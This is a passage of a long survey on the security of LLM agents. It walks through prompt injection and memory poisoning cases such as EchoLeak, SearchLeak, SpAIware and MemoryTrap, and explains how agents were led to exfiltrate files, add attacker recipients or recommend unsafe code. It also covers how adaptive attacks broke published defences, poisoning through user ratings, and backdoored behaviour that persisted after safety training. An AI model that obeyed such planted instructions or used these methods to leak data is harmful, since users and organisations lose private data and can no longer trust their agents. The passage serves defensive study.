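Ravia, who leads the team that found the EchoLeak flaw, writes in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025) that it could have exposed anything in Copilot's context, including chat history and any files Copilot had retrieved. He compares it to an old kind of software attack, in which a program with few rights gets one with more rights to act for it. In this case, a stranger's email could use Copilot's access to reach company files that the stranger had no right to read.

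Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim published the details in June, and confirmed that no customers were affected. The only known data theft using EchoLeak was a demonstration on a real product, and researchers had already demonstrated thefts from other products. Reddy and Gujral nevertheless call it the first known case of a prompt injection used to cause "concrete data exfiltration" in a production system. Ravia makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend, which is that earlier attacks needed the user to direct the chatbot to a hostile item or could take only limited data, whereas EchoLeak required no clicks.

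Fixing the flaw did not remove the combination that made it possible. In June 2026, the security firm Varonis disclosed another chain of flaws in the same product. An attack using it began with one click on a genuine microsoft.com link. According to Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), an attacker could have taken data including login codes, emails, meeting details and private files. The Next Web reported that Microsoft rated the flaw critical on its own scale, but ThreatCluster reports that Microsoft's advisory scored it 6.5 out of 10 on the industry's standard scale. ThreatCluster also describes SearchLeak as a proof of concept that Microsoft fixed in early June, with no attacks observed.

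### Exits that looked safe

In several of these cases, data left through a route that the designers had approved. EchoLeak used Microsoft's Teams service. Salesforce's agent sent data to a web address whose registration had lapsed but which the company still trusted. In January 2026, the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated an attack on Anthropic's Claude Cowork, which by default could contact only a short list of sites. Anthropic's own site was on the list, so the agent could upload the user's files to the attacker's account there.

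A case from July 2026 involved Claude's web-fetching tool. Anthropic had limited the tool to addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, so that a hostile page couldn't get Claude to write private data into a new address. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul found that Claude could reveal information to a hostile site through its choice of links there, and in his demonstration he obtained a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since removed the tool's permission to follow links on pages it has opened.

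All of these were demonstrations. They suggest that whether a trustworthy company owns a destination is the wrong test if other people can also receive data there.

### Connectors that bring their own instructions

A tool can mislead an agent before the agent uses it. Tool names and descriptions are part of the prompt, so whoever writes them can include instructions to the agent. Kim and colleagues call this tool poisoning, and use the same term for hostile code inside a tool. A description can also be dishonest about the tool. *A Survey on the Unique Security of Autonomous and Collaborative LLM Agents* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a security agent that picks a hostile plugin over a sound one because the hostile plugin's advertised accuracy makes it look better suited to the task.

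*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) includes a real incident in which a connector for the email service Postmark stole messages by blind copy. When a connector's own code does the copying, nobody needs to mislead the model, and training the model to resist injected instructions would not prevent the theft.

One unusual case involves a legitimate supplier. In late 2026, a developer in China was using an AI agent to run ordinary queries on Alibaba Cloud when some of the answers came back as instructions to the agent. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the agent was told to provide his login name, his email address, its model, its task and the instructions it was working under. This information was unrelated to his queries.

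Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent such responses. It called them a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, said a high rate of requests had triggered them, and promised to stop sending them as prompts. That explanation is incomplete, because the developer, who was a customer, also got the text from a single request. He sent no data, and there is no sign that any other agent did, although the company hasn't said whether it received any.

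The developer had correctly verified that the connection was genuine, but verifying who sent a piece of text doesn't establish that the agent should obey it.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the security company Zscaler found live websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. This is good evidence that people are trying such attacks, but it doesn't establish that any agent paid. The following month, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for this kind of attack. Researchers are also still finding new ways to attack agents. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four teams broke agents in four different ways within ten days in July.

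On 29 October, hackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, the largest loss of the year in which an AI tool played a part. According to the company's report, summarised in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), the attackers infected one engineer's computer through a tampered developer tool and another's through a coding test in a fake job interview. From the second computer, they used an internal AI tool to gain control of the systems of two developers who worked on the exchange's wallets. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to empty the wallets. By 3 November, about $2.85 billion had been frozen or intercepted.

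The harm was real and very large, but Constantin does not describe the attack as prompt injection. The attackers already controlled an employee's computer, so they could presumably give the tool orders as that employee. The case shows that connecting an AI tool to many internal systems helps an intruder who gets in by other means.

In September 2025, Willison told *The Economist* that nobody had yet lost millions of dollars to prompt injection. The best documented cases of 2026 don't clearly show a loss on that scale. Most are demonstrations on real products, a few are live attempts with no confirmed victim, and the theft at Binance seems to have worked differently. But companies have reasons not to publicise their losses, and a victim may not notice when an agent leaks data through an image or a web address.

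### Sorting threats by place and by time

Lists of attack types are a poor guide to where a defence should go. A widely used industry list puts the Postmark case under the same heading as a GitHub Copilot flaw that let project files run code. But the Postmark case calls for checking which connectors a company installs, while the Copilot flaw calls for isolating what tools return. Two frameworks from 2026 therefore start from the parts of the system rather than from types of attack.

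Kim and colleagues reviewed 128 papers and sorted attacks by how much access the attacker has. An outsider can plant instructions or false data, or tamper with tools. Someone who controls part of the user's input can add instructions directly, and someone with access to the agent's internals can corrupt the model or its memory. A designer can use this classification with the seven aspects of an agent's design to see what a proposed feature would expose.

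Chu divides an agent into seven layers: the model, planning, memory, tools, cooperation between agents, outside suppliers and oversight. Chu also asks how much time passes between an attack entering the system and doing harm.

| Class | Gap between entry and harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instantaneous | None | A web page misleads the agent as it reads |
| Within a session | Until the session ends at the latest | Early text changes a plan that the agent carries out later |
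| Across sessions | Days or weeks | An entry in memory misleads a later task |
| Not tied to sessions | Unlimited | A hidden trigger in the weights, or slow drift with no planted text |

The third class is hard to detect because the entry is saved in one session, which looks like an ordinary write, and used in another, which looks like an ordinary read. A company that checks each session separately could miss the connection.

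Chu assigned 116 papers to the 28 combinations of layer and time class, placing some papers in more than one. The six combinations of the top three layers with the two slowest time classes received 9 of the 144 assignments, or 6.3%, whereas an even spread would give them 21%. Chu argues that these neglected combinations contain the most severe threats. The research gap looks real, although one person sorted all the papers. The claim about severity rests on judgement, because nobody has measured the harm from these little-studied attacks.

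Chu makes the more ambitious claim that a defence at one layer can't detect an attack at another. The proof assumes that the defence looks at only one layer and that the attack leaves traces only in another, so the result nearly restates its assumptions. Many real attacks cross several layers. EchoLeak passed through retrieval, the model's answer and the software that displayed it, and a working check at any of those points might have stopped it. *A Survey on the Unique Security of Autonomous and Collaborative LLM Agents* is more cautious, and classifies each attack by where it first or mainly takes hold while accepting that it may spread.

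Ling, Yu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Toward Secure LLM Agents*, based on 247 papers. They find that research still focuses mainly on prompt injection and tool hijacking. Corrupted memory and attacks that spread between agents are growing concerns, but existing tests cover them poorly.

The two frameworks differ on how exposed memory is. Kim and colleagues define memory poisoning as direct manipulation by someone with access to the agent's internals, and consider attacks that need such access less practical. In Chu's framework, an outsider can reach memory through a document the agent retrieves, and Chu cites an experiment in which an entry was planted using only ordinary queries. If Chu is right, a memory store counts as a source that outsiders can write to, even when none of them has permission to open it.

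## How can planted content keep affecting a system through its memory?

Published attacks support Chu's view that outsiders can write to an agent's memory without permission to open it. Memory poisoning means planting false or hostile content in a memory store so that it influences later sessions. The attacker has to plant the content only once, whereas an ordinary prompt injection has to reach the model each time it has an effect.

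### Three events that can be weeks apart

A planted memory does harm only if the system stores it, retrieves it in a later session and then acts on it. In an example from *ZoneClaw* (2026), a user asks an OpenClaw agent to read the unread email and save anything new in its memory file. One email contains a made-up rule about who should receive copies of messages, and the agent saves the rule along with three genuine facts. In a later session, the user asks the agent to email Sarah and doesn't mention other recipients, so the agent follows the stored rule and adds one that the attacker chose.

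As Chu warned, each session looks ordinary by itself, the first like note-taking and the second like an office procedure. A monitoring program examined the first session's note but let it through because the rule came with a plausible compliance reason. To catch the problem in the second session, a check would need information about where the rule came from. *MemPoison* (2026) also covers attacks that combine several records, which a check may miss if it reads each record separately.

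The chance that an attack works is the product of three probabilities:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{stored}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{stored}) \times P(\text{acted on} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

For an attack through memory to work, the system must store the planted content, retrieve it later and act on it. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the attack works 73% of the time. If the first two steps each succeed 90% of the time but the system acts on the retrieved content only 10% of the time, the attack works 8% of the time. Studies often report the success rate of only one step, so a very high percentage may describe only how often the content was stored.

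### Who can write to memory

Users write to memory when they ask an assistant to remember something. A misleading link or a program running under their account can also trigger such a write. A web page, email or document can supply text that the agent saves on its own. If several people share a memory store, one of them can plant a record that another person's session retrieves. The agent also saves summaries of its own work, which can include text from any of these sources.

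*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways an agent comes to save something to memory. It may obey an explicit instruction to remember, follow a standing rule to save whatever seems important, condense a long conversation, or turn a finished task into a reusable skill. Only the first requires a command, so a filter that looks for commands can miss the rest. Skills are especially risky because the agent follows them as instructions. If a skill contains a planted step, the agent can take each run that finishes without an error as proof that the step belongs there, and an agent that refines its own skills may build further steps around it.

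Dash and colleagues tested attacks on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, and counted an attack as successful if the planted content reached the agent's memory store. On average, 50.46% of attacks succeeded. Agents that read and wrote memory more readily were easier to attack.

### Attacks that need less and less access

The AgentPoison attack, published in 2024, assumed the attacker could write directly to the memory store. Lin, Hao and colleagues report in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) that the attack succeeded at least 80% of the time after poisoning less than 0.1% of the data. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) calls this kind of attacker impractical because they would need the user's credentials.

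*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) describes MINJA, an attack that requires only ordinary use of the agent. One user's questions can lead the agent to store misleading records, which then affect other users. In a hospital, for example, a record might link one patient's number to another's, so that a doctor who asks about the first patient gets the second patient's data. The paper reports that over 95% of attempts planted a record and that over 70% of attacks succeeded on most datasets.

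In *InjecMEM*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cut the attacker's contact with the agent to a single message. They tested the attack on MemoryOS and MemGPT, two memory systems that save conversations automatically. MemoryOS retrieved the planted record for 46.5% of later questions on the chosen subject. The model then gave the attacker's answer in 76.6% of those cases, so the whole attack worked 35.6% of the time. On MemGPT, it worked 18.1% of the time.

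The attacker in this study couldn't see the memory store but had full access to the model's weights and used them to tune the message. Outsiders don't have the weights for ChatGPT or Claude, but anyone can download those of a popular open model. A message tuned to one size of model failed completely on two other sizes from the same family, although Tian and colleagues partly overcame this. They designed the attack for systems that keep the original text of a conversation, so it may not work on systems that rewrite all text before saving.

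In *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026), the attacker controls only a document that a user shares with an assistant, and has no access to the model's weights or contact with the agent. The researchers used an automatic search to find wording that made assistants store a false memory about the user. When the memory concerned the user's preferences or beliefs, GPT-5.5 stored it in 99.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 64.2%. When the memory was meant to change the agent's actions, the rates were 91.5% and 6.5%. A cruder attack, disguised as a customer review, succeeded in less than 5% of cases with either model. GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories when the researchers presented documents and memory tools in the style of Claude or Gemini, so the software around the model also affected the results.

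The planted memory's effect depended mainly on the subject of the later request. Across six models, a related request brought the memory back 90% to 98% of the time, compared with 3% to 18% for an unrelated one. For related requests, the whole attack succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of conversations and 3.0% to 66.0% of agent tasks, depending on the model. For unrelated requests, it succeeded at most 5% of the time.

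Pulipaka and colleagues also chose 25 attacks that had already worked in their tests and tried them by hand on live products. 24 of the 25 planted the memory in both ChatGPT and Claude. This confirms that real products were exposed, but it doesn't show that new attacks would succeed 96% of the time.

### Stores full of legitimate entries

One objection to these rates is that test memories are often small or empty, so the planted record has little competition. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tested this by repeating MINJA on a health records agent that could retrieve three records per question. When the memory held only two planted records, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with a small Llama model. After the researchers added six legitimate records, two of them about the same patient, success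 fell to 6.67% and 0%.

Success rose again, to 38% and 27%, when the agent retrieved ten records at a time. By then the researchers were planting four records, so the agent could retrieve all four along with the six legitimate ones. The test was very small, with 50 versions of one attack on one pair of patients, but it shows how much a result can depend on the ratio of the store's size to the number of records retrieved.

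In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test with GPT-5.6 Luna and five open-source memory systems. They added hostile text to a single tool result, then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks. In one version, the store already held about 50 harmless conversations totalling roughly 500 messages. The table shows the results of 124 runs per system.

| Memory system | Planted content stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Later tasks affected | Runs affected at least once |
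|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.6% | 38.0% | 4.7% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 5.3% | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 96.0% | 7.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 47.6% | 19.4% | 2.6% | 21.8% |
| Memora | 96.8% | 44.2% | 5.3% | 45.2% |

When memory already held legitimate entries from earlier conversations, the attack affected a smaller share of later tasks in all five systems. Those entries barely changed how often the planted content got into memory, but they made the systems much less likely to retrieve it later. The difference was largest for Letta. Without the earlier conversations, it retrieved planted content in 55.7% of later tasks, and a tuned attack affected 46% of similar tasks in a separate test. Letta always keeps a core section of its memory in the prompt, which helps an attacker whose text gets into that section. Yang and colleagues suggest that the existing entries kept the planted text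 out of it.

The objection is therefore right about the size of the rates, but a fuller store doesn't remove the danger. Memora's agent went wrong in only about one later task in 19, but each run had about 21 such tasks on average, so nearly half of its runs included at least one error. Fifty conversations is a modest history for a daily user, and a larger one might dilute the attack further.

The total size of the store may matter less than how much it contains on the attacker's subject. A planted record about a user's travel insurer competes with few others if the user has never discussed insurance, even if the store holds many conversations about cooking. In Tian and colleagues' tests, retrieval of the planted record fell from 61.4% for the first question on a subject to 35.4% over the first 50. The harmless conversations they added after the attack avoided that subject, so real histories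 might dilute a record about a favourite topic faster.

### Copies and shared stores

An agent that obeys a planted memory may then save a record of the task, including the planted instruction. Yang and colleagues found such copies in all five systems. With A-MEM and the tuned attack, the agent retrieved at least one copy in 63% of the tasks where it retrieved planted content. In 13%, it retrieved copies without the original entry, so deleting the original would not have helped. Several matching entries may also make an instruction look like established practice.

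Skills can pass on harm in a similar way. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent learned new skills from using old ones. Removing the harmful original skills restored little of the lost performance. Also removing every skill derived from them restored more, but not all of it.

A shared store also lets a planted record reach people who never saw the original source. Agents can also pass harmful content directly to each other. Lin and colleagues cite a simulation in which it spread among up to a million agents that chatted in random pairs. Real agents don't meet at random, so the simulation shows how harmful content can spread but can't predict how fast it would. In another experiment, agents whose instructions gave them harmful goals saved those goals for later agents, including agents that ran on different models. When the researchers switched off the memory feature,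 some agents left the goals in shared files instead.

### Planted memories outside the laboratory

In May 2024, soon after ChatGPT gained a memory, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported to OpenAI that a web page could plant false entries in that memory. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern. In June he sent a demonstration with more serious results, which he describes in *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* on his blog, Embrace The Red. After ChatGPT's Mac app read a hostile page, it stored an instruction that applied to every new chat. From then on, it sent the user's messages and its own replies to Rehberger's server by putting them in the address of an invisible image.

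OpenAI's September 2024 fix to the app only blocked the route by which the data left. Rehberger noted at the time that a website or document could still make ChatGPT store a memory. An attacker could therefore still plant a false fact or bias a recommendation, since neither requires sending data out.

Companies have since tried to plant recommendations of this kind. In February 2026, Microsoft reported finding 50 different prompts from 31 companies in links in email traffic over 60 days. The companies were real businesses in fields including health, finance and law, and one sold security products. Typically, the link was behind a button offering to summarise a page with AI. Clicking it opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, which asked for the summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Ready-made tools for adding such buttons were freely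 available, and their makers advertised them as a way to appear in AI answers more often.

Microsoft's count of attempts is the best evidence that people outside the security profession want to plant content in other people's assistants, but Microsoft did not measure how many attempts changed a recommendation. The attempts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and some behaviours previously reported in Copilot no longer worked when Microsoft tried them.

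By April 2026, Cisco had disclosed a different kind of attack, which its researchers named MemoryTrap. In their demonstration, a user asked Claude Code to set up a software project and approved installing the packages the project needed. One package contained hostile code that overwrote the agent's memory files for every project and changed its general settings. When the researchers later asked where to store a secret access key, the agent recommended putting it directly in the source code and gave no warning. The changes survived new sessions and restarts of the computer.

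Anthropic responded by removing users' memories from the system prompt, the part of the input with the most authority. It also told Cisco that it treats the machine's user, and any program running as that user, as fully trusted, and that users are responsible for checking what they install. This is reasonable as a response to how the attacker got in, since hostile code with the user's permissions could have done plenty of damage without an AI agent. But poisoning the memory also gave the attacker an agent that the user trusted and that would keep recommending unsafe code. Idan Habler, one of the Cisco researchers, explains in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026) how a single poisoned entry can also spread to other users and to the helper agents that an agent starts.

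### Hostile feedback and changed weights

If a system learns by changing its weights, an attacker can try to influence it through the feedback it trains on. The update that made GPT-4o more flattering used ratings from ordinary users. A coordinated group could give false ratings to push a model in the direction the group wants.

How many people this would take depends on how many others rate the same kind of answer. Suppose a thumbs-up counts as +1, a thumbs-down as −1, and the model becomes more likely to repeat an answer if its total is above zero. Honest users give a certain bad answer a thumbs-up 20% of the time, so their average rating is −0.6. With $h$ honest ratings and $m$ hostile ones, all thumbs-up, the total is

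$$m - 0.6h.$$

The attackers need 6,001 ratings to make the total positive if 10,000 honest users rate the answer, but only seven if ten do. Real training combines ratings with other signals, so these numbers aren't estimates for any product, but they suggest that rare subjects are the easiest to corrupt. A company's tests are also least likely to cover those subjects.

Published evidence on poisoned weights comes mostly from training data that researchers corrupted on purpose, not from ratings in a live product. Sunil and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Wan and colleagues poisoned models during instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. The models behaved differently only when a particular trigger appeared, so the change is hard to find with ordinary testing. They also cite a 2024 finding by Hubinger and colleagues that deceptive behaviour could persist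 after safety training. A company that notices a problem therefore can't assume that more safety training will remove it.

Deleting a poisoned record can be difficult if the system has copied it, but each copy is still text that someone can search for and read. Training a model on one hostile rating changes many weights slightly, and later updates change the same weights again, so nobody can pick out the attacker's part. The company can restore a checkpoint from before the attack if it knows when the attack began, or retrain the model without the hostile data if it can identify that data.

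A hidden change could go unnoticed for much longer than GPT-4o's flattery did, and the later a company discovers it, the more updates the company has to undo to restore a clean version. At Composer's fastest pace, discovering the change after 60 days would mean undoing 288 updates.

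## How often do attacks succeed, and what do the test figures mean?

Published attack success rates range from 0% to 100%, and attacks on the same defence can succeed 1% of the time in one test and over 95% of the time in another. Most of the difference comes from what the testers let the attacker do and what they counted as a success.

### How a test works

A prompt injection test needs a legitimate task, hostile text planted where the agent will read it, and a way to check what the agent did. Researchers still use and extend *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark that started with 97 tasks and 629 security test cases. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), it offers more than 900 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's task. They take place in four simulated settings: an office workspace, a bank, a travel booking service and a team chat.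 One combination might work like this:

1. The user asks the agent to summarise unread emails and forward the summary to a team lead.
2. One email contains planted text that tries to make the agent send calendar events to an outside server. The text is part of a realistic message, in a place where an outsider could really write.
3. The agent works as usual, with simulated tools that change a simulated mailbox and calendar.
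4. Ordinary code inspects the result. It checks whether the summary reached the team lead and whether any calendar events left.

The two checks score useful work and safety separately, and neither score means much alone. An agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of 0% but does no useful work. Checking the mailbox with code also avoids relying on a language model judge, which an attack can fool too.

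AgentDojo also gives the agent the attacker's task as an ordinary request from its user, to test whether the agent is able to do it. Suppose an agent completes half of the attackers' tasks when its user asks, and 20% of them when an attacker plants the request. The attack then worked on about 40% of the tasks the agent was able to do. A more capable model with the same weakness would have an overall attack success rate above 20%.

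The attacks in the original AgentDojo were fairly simple, as its creators acknowledged. A newer benchmark, AgentDyn, has longer tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, and some of the outside text the agent reads contains instructions that help with its task. *StepGuard* (2026) uses both benchmarks to test a model that reviews an agent's tool calls before they run.

### Figures from 2026

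Anthropic publishes unusually detailed figures, broken down by setting, number of attempts and safeguards. The setting alone can greatly affect the success rate. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment without safeguards failed. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded.

The broadest recent test comes from the security firm Gray Swan, which developed it with Anthropic, AISI and AISI's US counterpart, CAISI. It has 28 scenarios covering coding, other tools and screen control, and uses 1,130 attacks that work across many situations. The Japanese site TechFeed reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time when the attacker had one attempt and 2.0% of the time when the attacker had 15 attempts. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.5% and 5.5%. The test replaced an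 older one on which Claude models had scored close to the best possible.

Safeguards around the model can matter more than the choice of model. VentureBeat later reported that 31.5% of attack attempts succeeded when Opus 4.8 controlled a browser without safeguards. With safeguards on, the figure was 0.5%, and with extended reasoning also turned off, it was zero across all 129 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of zero for Opus 5, also across 129 browser scenarios. The headline overstates the result, since Opus 4.8 had already reached zero in one configuration and Opus 5 still had a 2.0% rate in Gray Swan's broader test.

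A model can also improve against some attacks while getting worse against others. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the model is more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports similar or better results on every prompt injection evaluation it includes. But Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that Opus 5.5 got worse at handling hostile text that users paste in themselves. Pasted text reaches the model inside the user's own message, so its position doesn't show that someone else wrote it. An employee could therefore be at more risk when pasting in a customer's complaint than when letting the agent open it as a web page.

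OpenAI's figures are harder to use. For GPT-5.5, the company reported one score, for resistance to known attacks that arrive through connectors. It later tested GPT-5.6 more widely. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for attacks made directly through the chat, and higher rates for attacks through tools and outside content. Attacks through tools and outside content matter more for an agent, because strangers can write what it reads there.

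None of these figures is for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest public models in December 2026. They also don't show which company's models are safest, because the companies used different attacks and settings and counted success differently.

### What happens when the attacker tries again

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% success rate as a meaningful risk and not a solved problem. Repeated attempts are a good reason to agree. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

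$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

With a 1% chance per attempt and 100 attempts, this is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

Real attempts don't follow this formula closely. The table compares its predictions with measured results, including some for Opus 4.5 from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The rows come from three different tests, so only the two rows for Gray Swan's current benchmark are comparable.

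| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan's current benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's current benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Opus 4.5, an earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Opus 4.5, an earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |
| Opus 4.6, screen control without safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |

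The formula overestimates the attack success rate in every row. For Opus 4.5, the overestimate grew from about 5 percentage points at 10 attempts to 36 at 100. This is probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. In an extreme case, an agent might fail every time in one scenario out of 100 and never in the other 99. The attack success rate would then be 1% after either one attempt or 100. Attempts can also be so similar that whatever stops the first also stops the next.

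With safeguards on, attackers who had 200 attempts still succeeded at least once against Opus 4.6's screen control 57.1% of the time.

An attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than the formula predicts. If the chance of success starts at 1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points after every failed attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is over 99%. The true figure may therefore be above or below 63%, depending on how much the scenarios vary and how much the attacker learns.

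A success rate also depends on whether the test counts attempts or scenarios. Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive attacks on Claude Fable 5 in coding tasks had a success rate of 0.41%, with 200 attempts in each scenario. If this is the share of attempts that worked, the successes could all have come from a few weak scenarios, perhaps less than 1% of them. If instead no scenario had more than one success, attackers would have broken $0.0041 \times 200$, or 82%, of the scenarios. A security team that wants to know how many kinds of task are vulnerable needs the rate per scenario.

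### When the attack fits the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attacks designed specifically to break them. Most of these defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. For each one, the researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, picked the method they thought most likely to break it, usually a program that generated attacks and used the results to improve them. They gave the program plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much computing power that required.

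| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Use a separate model to screen for attacks | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to screen for attacks | 71% |
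| MELON | Runs the agent again with a harmless request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

AgentDojo's ready-made attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and MetaSecAlign had reported a 2% attack success rate. Two more defences against prompt injection, StruQ and Data Sentinel, failed in every case the researchers tried. The remaining two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, did no better. They are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get around the model's rules.

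People were even more effective than programs. Over 500 took part in an online competition to break the defences. The search program succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, and the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

The 95% rate is for attacks that a long search has fitted to the defence, so it doesn't mean that 95% of hostile emails would work. The 1% rate comes from a fixed set of attacks written in advance. The researchers also gave the program some help that a stranger might lack, such as the screening model's confidence in each verdict. This advantage is smaller than it looks, because anyone can run the publicly available screening models at home and practise on them.

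A fixed test set measures resistance to attacks that people already know. A developer can train a defence on the same or similar examples and still not stop new attacks. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks. They concluded that no experiment can prove a defence secure, and that researchers can only try hard to break it and fail. A screening model can still be worth having, since it stops some crude attacks and is easy to add.

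Developers have started to test against attackers who adapt. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes how Google DeepMind continuously runs adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini. Anthropic's 0.41% for Fable 5 also comes from adaptive attacks, and Opus 4.8 had a rate of 2.09% in the same test. A low rate against adaptive attacks is better evidence than a low score on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but it still depends on how inventive the attacker was. For example, the 1% rate that PYMNTS discusses comes from an adaptive attacker who combined known techniques, so a new technique might do better.

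Another approach is to limit by design what outside text can cause an agent to do, instead of relying on the model to recognise attacks. Microsoft's FIDES system tries to do this. None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested worked this way, so their results don't show that this approach fails.

### Tasks where the agent should follow what it reads

Most benchmarks make prompt injection look easier to recognise than it is. In the AgentDojo example, the user's request contains everything the agent needs to know, so any instruction in an email is suspect. Real requests often leave some of this out. An employee might ask an agent to set up a program by following its installation guide, or to rebook a customer if the airline's notice says the flight is cancelled. The agent has to act on outside text to do either job.

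Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) call these context-dependent tasks. Their review of 78 papers, *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, found that existing benchmarks and defences largely overlook them. Leaving these tasks out of benchmarks favours defences that make an agent ignore outside text. Suppose 30% of the tasks a company gives its agent depend on instructions in documents. A defence that blocks all such instructions could prevent the agent from completing up to 30% of its tasks, but a benchmark without context-dependent tasks would not show this loss.

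Researchers tested eight defences on AgentPI, a benchmark they built with five kinds of context-dependent task. No defence protected the agent reliably while keeping it useful and fast. Defences that controlled the agent's actions could enforce strict limits, but some cost up to three times as much to run as an unprotected agent, and others refused so early that the agent was useless for complex tasks. Defences that only filtered or marked text were cheap to run but failed against more sophisticated attacks. Several defences had looked effective on older benchmarks because they suppressed the outside text.

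The review also found that most evaluations of defences still used attacks written by hand, although 14 of the 37 papers on attacks used automated search to find wording that works.

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) argues that prompt injection is a family of attacks and that a single average success rate hides the differences between them. Emailing a file to a supplier may be what the user wanted in one task and theft in another. The paper therefore uses nine dimensions to classify attacks by the planted instruction, the user's task and the surrounding system. This would help a company see whether a test resembles its own use. A low average is of little use to a travel company, for example, if the few attacks that worked all involved bookings.

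Current tests also focus on whether an attack succeeds immediately in a limited environment, as Ling and colleagues found, so the tests can miss a planted memory that does harm in a later session.

### Applying a test rate to a real agent

A low success rate is most informative about attackers who spread the same hostile text widely and hope that some agent obeys it. Suppose the travel company's agent reads 100,000 outside documents a month and one in 1,000 contains an attack. The company should expect one successful attack every five months at a success rate of 0.2%, and five a month at 5%. Reducing the rate is therefore worthwhile, although these estimates assume that the attacks resemble those in the test.

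The same calculation doesn't work for an attacker who targets this company specifically. They can buy the same product, try hundreds of attacks on their own copy and send only the one that works there. That email's chance of success could be far higher than 0.2%, and unlike a burst of failed attempts, it gives the company little chance to notice and respond.

If no attack succeeds in any of 129 test scenarios, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be as high as 2.3%, with 95% confidence. This bound holds only if the scenarios are a random sample of the situations the agent will face, and testers don't choose them that way.

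An attack success rate measured with safeguards on also doesn't apply to the same model in software without them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

The acceptable success rate depends on how much damage one attack could do. A 1% rate may be tolerable for an agent that can at worst issue a £20 refund, but not for one that can export the customer database.

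## How can a system that keeps changing be evaluated?

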